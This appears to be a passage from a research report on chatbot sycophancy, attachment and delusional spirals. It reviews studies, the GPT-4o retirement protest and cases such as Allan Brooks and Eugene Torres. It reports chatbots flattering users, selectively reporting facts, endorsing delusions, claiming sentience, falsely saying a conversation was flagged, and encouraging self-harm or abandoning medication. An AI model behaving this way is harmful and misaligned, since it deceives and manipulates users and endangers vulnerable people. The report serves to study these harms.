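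They identified three types. In escapist roleplay, people lose themselves in invented stories. With a pseudosocial companion, they treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. In an epistemic rabbit hole, they keep asking questions and following up the answers. The user's investment is in a fictional world, a relationship or a line of thought, respectively. Tess partly fits the last two types, as she is fond of the app and keeps returning to her theory about Ruth. Different remedies also seemed to help different people. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity appeared more useful for escapist roleplay.

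The study describes compulsive use but can't show how common it is, because the researchers looked for people who already thought they had a problem. Critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word, since there is little evidence that many users suffer serious harm. The types also show that compulsive use doesn't require manipulation. Someone can stay up until four in the morning with a story they mostly wrote themselves, even if the chatbot does nothing but continue it.

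### When a familiar model disappears

When a chatbot is changed or shut down, users' reactions show how much they had invested in it. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, some users described the change as the death of their companion. After another app, Soulmate, shut down, Jaime Banks found that some people rebuilt their companion on a different service, while others grieved as if for a person. Those who rebuilt their companion evidently thought it could move with them, which made leaving the company much easier.

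Something similar happened at a much larger service on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% described depending on the model for work, and some did both. One person wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others complained that removing GPT-4o wasted the considerable time they had spent learning to get good work out of it.

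Those posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Not all the anger was about attachment. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to also mention users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) likewise collected comments ranging from a Japanese user who had cried all morning to an English speaker who found the new model worse at reasoning.

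*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) nevertheless interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment about what the new model could do. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be a striking case of escalation, but the protest doesn't establish that it happened. People can campaign to bring back a product that hasn't manipulated them, as they did with the old Coca-Cola in 1985.

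The dispute lasted well beyond the first week. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts written between August 2025 and March 2026 about the model's removal, changes in its behavior, and OpenAI's management of it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. The switch may have protected some people, but for someone attached to GPT-4o, it meant their companion could change without warning just when they were upset.

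OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to a company figure reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is several hundred thousand people. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its manner.

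GPT-4o was also the model whose flattery had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. Its most loyal users could have read about this in the news, and many fought to keep the model anyway. This fits premise 3, but these users may also have reasonably judged that the company had fixed the problem. Without a comparison with new users, the protest cannot settle the question.

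## Why a careful user can still be misled

Attachment may explain why some people kept trusting GPT-4o after reading that it flattered them, but a user can be misled without it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who has no feelings about the chatbot and never makes an error of logic, yet can still become almost certain of something false. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and continued anyway, so carelessness, a common explanation for such beliefs, fits their cases poorly.

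### How the model works

The simulated user is Bayesian. When she receives evidence about a claim, she works out how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies her odds on the claim by that ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way does not change her belief.

The conversation concerns a single question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In the simulations the vaccine is safe, but the user starts undecided. Each round has four steps:

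1. The user voices an opinion. She voices each view as often as she believes it, so if she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The chatbot draws two facts about the question, like two headlines from the day's news. Most facts point toward the truth, but some point away from it, since a safe vaccine occasionally causes a bad reaction.
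3. The chatbot picks one fact to report.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just expressed. Chandra and colleagues tested two kinds of sycophantic chatbot, neither of which has access to the truth about whether the vaccine is safe. One may invent facts, and the other may only choose between the two real ones.

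The sycophancy rate is the probability that the chatbot chooses a given reply to please the user rather than impartially. The researchers put this rate at very roughly 50% to 70% for leading models, citing measurements by Aaron Fanous and colleagues. They count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. Someone that confident might cancel a vaccination appointment.

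### What follows from the settings

Chandra and colleagues gave each fact a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing toward the falsehood. The figures in the rest of this part were calculated for this report from those settings and do not appear in the paper.

A user who takes the chatbot for an impartial source multiplies her odds in favor of one side by 60/40, or 1.5, whenever it reports a fact supporting that side. If she starts at even odds and hears one fact suggesting the vaccine is dangerous, her odds that it is dangerous become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Each fact suggesting safety cancels out one suggesting danger. Once she has heard 12 more facts suggesting danger than suggesting safety, her odds are about 130 to 1, and she is 99.2% sure. A difference of 11 would leave her at 98.9%, just short of the threshold.

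A chatbot that may invent facts can confirm what the user says every time, but one that never lies can only report facts it has drawn. Suppose it draws two facts each round, each with a 60% chance of favoring safety. When the user falsely says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both facts favor safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore supports the falsehood in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she says that the vaccine is safe, it reports a fact suggesting danger only if both facts do, which happens in 16% of rounds.

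The chatbot's overall effect depends on how often she voices each view, and so on what she already believes:

| User's confidence in the falsehood | Replies supporting the falsehood, impartial chatbot | Replies supporting the falsehood, chatbot that always flatters but never lies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

For an undecided user, the flattering chatbot supports the falsehood exactly as often as the impartial one, and it helps someone who already leans toward the truth. But once a user's confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%, the flattering chatbot's average reply pushes her further from the truth. Three confirmations of the falsehood in a row at the start of a conversation are enough to take her past that point, and they could easily come from an unlucky run of real headlines.

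If the conversation had no time limit, an undecided user would have about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood at some point with this chatbot, and less than a 1% chance with an impartial one. She would hear only true facts from either chatbot.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Users who did not know about the sycophancy split into two groups. One quickly became sure of the truth and the other of the falsehood, because each group voiced its view more often and received more support for it.

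| User | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware that it may flatter | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot at every sycophancy rate tested, reaching half of all conversations when it always flatters | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even at a rate of 10% |
| Aware that it may flatter | Far fewer spirals; more than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 10% to 50%, with a decline from 60% upward | Fewer spirals than among unaware users; more than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 20% and above |

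Inventing facts would mislead an unaware user even without flattery, so the researchers also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every sycophancy rate. Responding to the user's opinion therefore caused more spirals than invention alone, which supports premise 2 of the central argument, at least in a model this simple.

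The aware user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, including that it may make things up, but she doesn't know how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely and estimates the real one as the conversation goes on. On average, she estimates it fairly well, and when the rate is high she discounts what she hears and stays close to undecided. But she can do worse than this in individual conversations if she is unlucky.

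Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can raise the rate at which a judge convicts, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Some of the evidence is informative, so the judge is right to consider it, and the prosecutor benefits from that.

The paper's title does not convey that there is a limit to how often this can happen. A standard result in probability shows that someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how her evidence is produced has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the aware user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so her chance can exceed it at some rates, but it cannot be far above it at every rate. The more alarming results come from the unaware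 user, who reasons perfectly from a wrong assumption about her source. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that awareness makes some of the increases small, but reply that small increases matter when there are many users. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who remarked that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

### Why moderate flattery and selected truths are hard to catch

A user who knows that chatbots can flatter is safer with one that flatters her all the time than with one that does so half the time, because constant flattery is easier to detect. If she is undecided about vaccines, she voices each view about equally often, and a chatbot that always flatters backs whichever view she has just voiced, inventing facts where necessary. She soon realizes that she can't learn anything about vaccines from its replies, and stops basing her beliefs on them.

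A chatbot that flatters the user half the time is honest the other half, so she has good reason to keep listening. But she has to judge both the chatbot and the vaccine from the same replies. A run of reports about bad reactions could mean that the chatbot is flattering her or that the vaccine is dangerous, and she has to give some weight to each explanation. In the simulations, flattery increased the number of spirals even when the chatbot flattered 50% of the time, which was exactly the average rate she had expected at the start.

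Flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot selects truths than when it invents claims, because it agrees with the user less often. From the same settings, we can calculate that an impartial chatbot would agree with an undecided user in 50% of rounds, and one that always flatters and can invent claims would agree in 100%. A chatbot that flatters whenever it can but never lies would agree in 74%, almost the same rate as an inventing chatbot that flatters only half the time. Judged by agreement alone, constant selection therefore looks like moderate flattery. Chandra and colleagues found that the truthful chatbot misled aware users more than the inventing one did, and they suspect this was because its flattery was harder to detect statistically.

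The aware user also cannot simply ignore what a truthful flatterer reports, because its facts are real. Suppose she knew for certain that it always selected facts and never invented them. A fact supporting her opinion should then multiply the odds that she is right by about 1.3 instead of 1.5, because the chatbot would have looked for one. A fact against her opinion should divide those odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because it means that both of the chatbot's facts went against her. Similarly, a person might take advice to apologize more seriously when it comes from a friend who always takes their side.

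As with the persuasive bookshop chatbot, checking each statement would not expose this kind of selection. Requiring chatbots to cite reliable sources would still help. In the simulations, limiting the chatbot to true facts prevented many, but not all, spirals among unaware users.

### A spiral without attachment or a plan

The model includes no affection, money or confidences that the user could lose, and the chatbot isn't trying to lead her to a particular conclusion. The chatbot would confirm that the vaccine is safe just as readily. She can still spiral into a false belief, only because she and the chatbot keep responding to each other.

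So the central argument does not need premise 3 to reach its conclusion, at least where the influence concerns a belief. The version with the unaware user meets the other two conditions, because she cannot see how the chatbot chooses its replies and it adapts them to her. Investment could still matter outside the model. The simulation keeps the user talking for 100 rounds, but a real person can get bored and leave, and someone fond of a chatbot is more likely to stay.

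Whether a spiral of this kind is manipulation depends on the definition. It isn't if manipulation requires someone to hide an influence on purpose or intend a mistake. On Klenk's account it probably is, because the chatbot picks facts for their effect on the user's approval, regardless of whether they show her the reasons that bear on the question. The answer is less clear under the definition adopted in this report. Each true fact is a real reason, but a user who is unaware of the selection takes it for a fair sample, so it gets around her judgment. It is harder to say what has gone wrong with the judgment of a user who is aware of the selection, makes every allowance she should, and still ends up mistaken. Her mistake looks more like bad luck, though the chatbot raised the odds of it.

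The model's most important omission is probably other people. Its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. If an unaware user talking to the truthful flatterer also heard one unselected fact from another source for every fact from the chatbot, the point at which the chatbot's influence turns against her would rise from 71% confidence in the falsehood to about 92%, by this report's own calculation. With two outside facts for each one from the chatbot, the evidence would on average pull her back toward the truth however sure she was. Tess gave up this protection when she stopped talking to Omar.

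### Does the model describe real people?

Chandra and colleagues go too far in treating the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, so that if she is vulnerable, everyone is. She gives every report its full weight, while a stubborn or inattentive person might ignore most of them and never spiral. Researchers need to test whether people resemble her enough for the model to matter.

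*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a similar mathematical argument and tests it on people. In this version, the chatbot makes up examples that fit whatever the user currently believes, and the user takes them for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths show that a large group of such users would get no closer to the truth on average, while each user grew more confident in her own guess.

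The test used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two." Seeing 8, 10, 12 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would, because it fits only the real rule. Over three rounds, 557 people received sequences from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 and gave their best guess and their confidence in it.

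When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses, with sequences that were also supposed to obey the real rule, 8.4% found it. With the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about choosing sequences, 5.9% found it. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one.

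These results support the claim that true but selected examples can mislead people. But the puzzle is an unusually favorable test of that claim, because psychologists know it as a case where people learn nothing from confirming examples. When the chatbot deliberately gave examples that contradicted people's guesses, only 14.1% found the rule, not significantly more than with confirming examples. More people also dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition), so those who stayed in it may have been better at the puzzle.

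The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,510 Americans a series of decisions drawn from 30 kinds of problem, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate someone's tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the condition, they then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

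The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it and being more flattering than critical in all 30 problems. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. They should have ended up further apart if flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. Even the more sycophantic chatbot did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot, though it did reduce the convergence.

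Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people know from experience roughly how much chatbots flatter, and allow for it. A slanted answer can still contain useful facts, and someone who corrects for the usual slant can learn from them. If so, flattery misleads people only when they don't expect it or when it exceeds what they are used to. In support of this, opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. The frequent users could differ in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that most adults in 2026 know chatbots flatter.

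The experiment provides less evidence about spirals. Conversations lasted at most four minutes and averaged about nine messages, counting both sides, while even the model's user needs at least 12 rounds to become 99% sure. Participants had also only just formed their leanings, and they moved on to a new problem after each decision. If people do correct for the flattery they are used to, the risk would come when flattery suddenly increases, as it did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, or when a product flatters some users much more than others.

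Other theorists have changed the model's assumptions. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models confidence as changing continuously, with random disturbances. A belief can settle at either of two levels of confidence, one of which is delusional. The 71% point in the calculation above is similar to the boundary between these levels.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proposes that sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards the chatbot for agreeing. In its model, answers that confirm what the user expects receive less scrutiny than surprising ones. This alone shifts answers toward the user's beliefs, even though the user knows the company's policy. If the model is right, removing the reward for flattery from training would not fully eliminate sycophancy.

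The feedback loop has some support outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed chat logs that contained delusions and found that a statistical model in which the human and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the human influenced the chatbot. A better fit is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

### What people notice when they are looking

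Even a careful user has to recognize flattery before she can correct for it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users about 11 short scenarios, each showing a different dark pattern. Participants saw two replies to the same request, one with the pattern and one without, and said whether either seemed manipulative. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that one reply in each pair was designed to be manipulative.

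On average, people recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. Shi and colleagues also report 310 recognitions in 374 comparisons, or 83%. They don't explain the difference, but the interviewers described each pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who recognized it only after hearing the description.

Participants recognized some kinds of manipulation more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed unrequested product links. Only half noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation. Praise is harder to recognize as manipulation than a false claim to be a licensed counselor, because it sounds like ordinary politeness and breaks no obvious rule. How well participants said they understood AI was not clearly related to how much they recognized.

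Participants who missed a pattern often excused it as normal behavior. In one scenario, a user had stopped taking medication and the chatbot congratulated them on their spiritual courage. One participant found this "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after considering the more cautious reply. Others cared mainly about whether the chatbot had answered the question. Some doubted themselves more than the chatbot, including one who would have accepted its flattering estimate of their intelligence without evidence.

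People sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they recognized the pattern. This happened in 57 of 310 such cases, or 18%. The share was 32% for flattery but only 3% for product links. One participant knew that an estimate of their IQ was inflated and still wanted the number. Another described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." The model does not include users like these, because its aware user cares only about getting the answer right.

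Most people objected once they recognized a pattern, but they differed on whether they could do anything about it. Some planned to check other sources or tell the chatbot to stop advertising. Others thought their only option was to stop using it.

These detection rates are probably well above those in ordinary use. The participants were all under 30, had a second reply to compare, and answered a direct question about manipulation. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, where participants were busy with other tasks, most flagged none of the scripted dark patterns.

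### What people notice in their own conversations

When people ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, they have less to compare its answer with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat each person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People whose conduct it treated as justified ended up more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were somewhat less willing to apologize or make amends.

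Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more. The other chatbot had been told to find fault, so the comparison makes the effect of flattery look larger than it would against a neutral adviser. But participants called the two chatbots objective, fair or honest about equally often, even though the supportive one had been told in advance to take the user's side.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found the same failure to notice bias in political conversations, across three experiments with 3,285 people. People saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. The model's aware user treats agreement as possible flattery, whereas these participants seem to have treated disagreement as a sign of bias. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain,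 so a user on guard against compliments would be watching for the less important influence.

User ratings are no better as a warning. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a set of factual questions, the version instructed to be objective was right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet 200 people who each discussed policy with one of the four versions did not rate the sycophantic ones significantly differently from the default. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences. It also found no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions, so sycophancy that users don't notice does not always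 have much influence.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Each had used both, while Naveed and Fain's participants used only one version. People may be able to sense too much flattery when they have something to compare it with, but most users of a single chatbot have no such comparison.

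Knowing about the flattery may not be enough either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found that a banner saying the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less but did not reliably make them less sure that they were right. The model's aware user, by contrast, would have discounted each reply.

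Some users create their own comparisons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who gave it deliberately flawed arguments to see whether it would object, put the same question to other chatbots, or looked for inconsistent answers. Some asked ChatGPT to write instructions against flattery, and several eventually switched to another service.

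Such tests could work because, in the model, a flattering chatbot's replies depend on the opinion the user has just stated. Stating the opposite opinion in a new conversation should therefore bring out the facts it left out the first time. Tess could have described the quarrel as Ruth would tell it. If the app had memory, she would have had to turn it off first, or the chatbot might have used earlier conversations to work out which side was hers.

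## What records of real conversations show

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi because his young son wanted him to watch a video about it. Over the next three weeks, Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analyzed his transcript for an article that also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

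### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, in a conversation of more than a million words. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him that everything was real. He also tried to warn other people. According to WAER (2026), he began to doubt the claims when nobody responded, and stopped believing them after he took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. Brooks had suicidal thoughts and later went into therapy.

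The three conditions all appear in Brooks's case, some more clearly than others. He couldn't see what the software was able to do. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler studied the logs and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Nolan (2025), in *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*). But there is no sign that anyone had given ChatGPT the goal of persuading him of anything about mathematics, so a notice of the chatbot's purpose, like the one that weakened the campaign chatbot, would have contained little. The flattering update of April 2025 can't explain the episode either, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by the end of that month.

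ChatGPT also adapted to Brooks in a simple way. Its replies built on what he had just written, and each reply became part of the context for the next. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course (Longreads (2025)). A chatbot that encouraged every amateur mathematician equally would have done Brooks much the same harm, so his case cannot show that ChatGPT had learned what worked on him in particular.

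His investment is easier to see. According to Futurism, he had used ChatGPT since its early days for recipes and financial advice, so he had reason to think it useful. By the third week, he had also put hundreds of hours into a theory and warned people about it. Yet he gave up the theory once a second chatbot contradicted ChatGPT. His investment may have delayed that step, but he seems mainly to have lacked an independent opinion, because for most of the three weeks he had taken his doubts to ChatGPT itself.

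Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had a more dangerous experience with ChatGPT. When he asked about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation, it told him he was one of the "Breakers," souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It reportedly encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and he did (Ha, 2025, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*). Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality (Longreads, 2025).

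Torres's case looks more like the story of Tess and her sister. The chatbot's influence spread from a philosophical question to his medicines and his family, and it cut him off from people who might have argued with him. Like Brooks's case, it shows a false belief growing, but it also shows a chatbot directing someone's conduct. The press reported both cases because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show what usually happens, even in conversations that start the same way.

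### Nineteen people's chat logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the full chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and others through journalists or an online survey. Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

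The researchers read samples of every log and drew up 28 codes for what a message might do, such as express romantic interest or endorse a delusion. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to every message, using the three messages before it as context.

Users endorsed a delusion in about 15% of their messages, and chatbots did so in about 29% of theirs. Chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in roughly a fifth of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it at least five times. About half the logs involved a pseudoscientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and fell in love with the character. Another repeatedly pasted the same ritual text into new conversations to bring "their" chatbot back, which would have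 kept the delusion going when a fresh conversation might have ended it.

In the best-known result, Moore and colleagues write that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These are odds ratios, according to a figure caption in the paper. They cannot be ratios of probabilities, because chatbots expressed romantic interest in more than a fifth of their messages overall, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%. The published counts imply that the chatbot had about a 31% chance of expressing romantic interest in any three messages. In the three messages after a user did so, the chance was about 77%, or about two and a half times as high.

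Even that comparison mixes different people. The 31% is an average over all the logs, including long stretches about physics with no flirting. Someone in a romantic roleplay will get romantic replies before and after any given message, so part of the difference reflects the kind of conversation rather than the chatbot's response to one remark.

Conversations also continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This shows little more than that romantic messages were concentrated in long conversations, because the calculation adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came as a fraction of the whole. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 100 has 50. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that affection could have lengthened the conversations, or that people could have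 become affectionate because they had been talking for so long. The farewell experiments on companion apps are better evidence that a chatbot's words can keep people from leaving, although only for a minute or two.

### Messages about suicide and violence

Two of the researchers checked by hand every message in which Gemini had detected suicidal or violent thoughts from a user. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about harming others. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

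The March 2026 version of the paper says the chatbot encouraged violence after 17% of violent messages in one passage, but gives the figure as 33.3% elsewhere. The lower figure may be a slip, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. That version also puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Moore and colleagues give only the 33.3% and the "more than 70%" in their summary of the version published at the FAccT conference later that year, so these are the figures to use.

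Neither figure is very solid. When human raters checked ten replies that Gemini had marked as encouraging violence, they agreed with it on only three. Gemini may do better on replies that directly follow a threat, but the true share could be well below a third. Nearly all the violent messages seem to have come from two people. The sycophancy figure is high partly because the category is broad. It includes restating what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36% of their messages and good counselors also do.

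### How far to trust the codes

Across all 28 codes, Gemini's agreement with the majority of three human raters was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Gemini's agreement with the human majority was close to 0.9 for romantic interest and for claims of sentience, so the main results about relationships rest on fairly reliable labels. It was 0.24 for messages that gave the user's ideas grand significance, and human raters confirmed only four of the 13 that Gemini had flagged. The paper's estimate that 37.5% of chatbot messages did this is therefore probably much too high.

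The sample is a larger problem than the labels. People volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Some of the 19 had already appeared in news stories, so the study doesn't independently confirm those stories. Three people account for more than half of the messages. Most importantly, the study has no comparison group. Someone who spent hundreds of hours writing fantasy novels with ChatGPT, and came to no harm, might have received as much praise and as many declarations of love.

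The study establishes that these conversations took place and what was in them, which people's memories alone could not. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals, and Moore and colleagues report that the interviews corroborate the logs. Journalists had also confirmed some of the events that users described.

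### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Only a company can see how often such conversations happen among all its users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

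This definition concerns outcomes, so it only partly overlaps with manipulation. Claude could disempower someone through an honest mistake, which isn't manipulation. If Claude flattered someone into a true belief, it would have manipulated them without disempowering them.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. A conversation could be rated severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot or the user left all moral questions to Claude.

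| What could be distorted | Typical case | Severe potential | User appeared to act on it, or adopt the belief | Usual course within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that the user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Escalates |
| Value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic," and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Stays stable |
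| Actions | Claude writes a breakup message, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Stays stable, though many escalate |

The first rate is 0.076% in the paper, and the other two come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Milder cases of each type were much more common, appearing in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

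Even at the lowest of these rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, if it behaved as Claude did.

According to the last column of the table, conversations that put users' beliefs at risk usually escalated. The user sought validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it with a larger claim. This is consistent with the simulated conversations and the mathematical model of a spiral. Claude rarely fabricated anything outright. When people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, they mostly kept asking for the same kind of help at the same level. Escalation therefore seems typical of one kind of harmful conversation, not all of them. These patterns are less certain than the basic rates because the researchers estimated them by having Claude read summaries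 of groups of conversations.

### Vulnerability, attachment and deference

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors," which are not harmful in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations, severe attachment in one in 1,200, severe dependence in one in 2,500, and "authority projection" in one in 3,900. In the last group, people treated Claude as a master or a divine being, and some asked its permission for everyday decisions.

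Disempowerment potential was generally more common when each factor was more severe. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, people were also more likely to show signs of having acted or of having adopted a false belief when the factors were more severe. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links with these signs.

This is some of the best evidence from real use for premise 3 of the central argument, that investment makes a chatbot harder to doubt or leave, but it is only a correlation. A person in crisis may become attached to Claude and also make rash decisions without the attachment causing those decisions. The same model also rated both the attachment and the harm from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming overall could have received high ratings on everything.

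### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern reversed when people appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgment, and their approval fell well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. One summary of these cases includes the quotes "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." The reversal is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign for identifying these cases.

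People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They continued to rate their conversations above average, and most expressed no regret. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to warn others or press thumbs down, so the worst distortions of belief may produce the fewest complaints.

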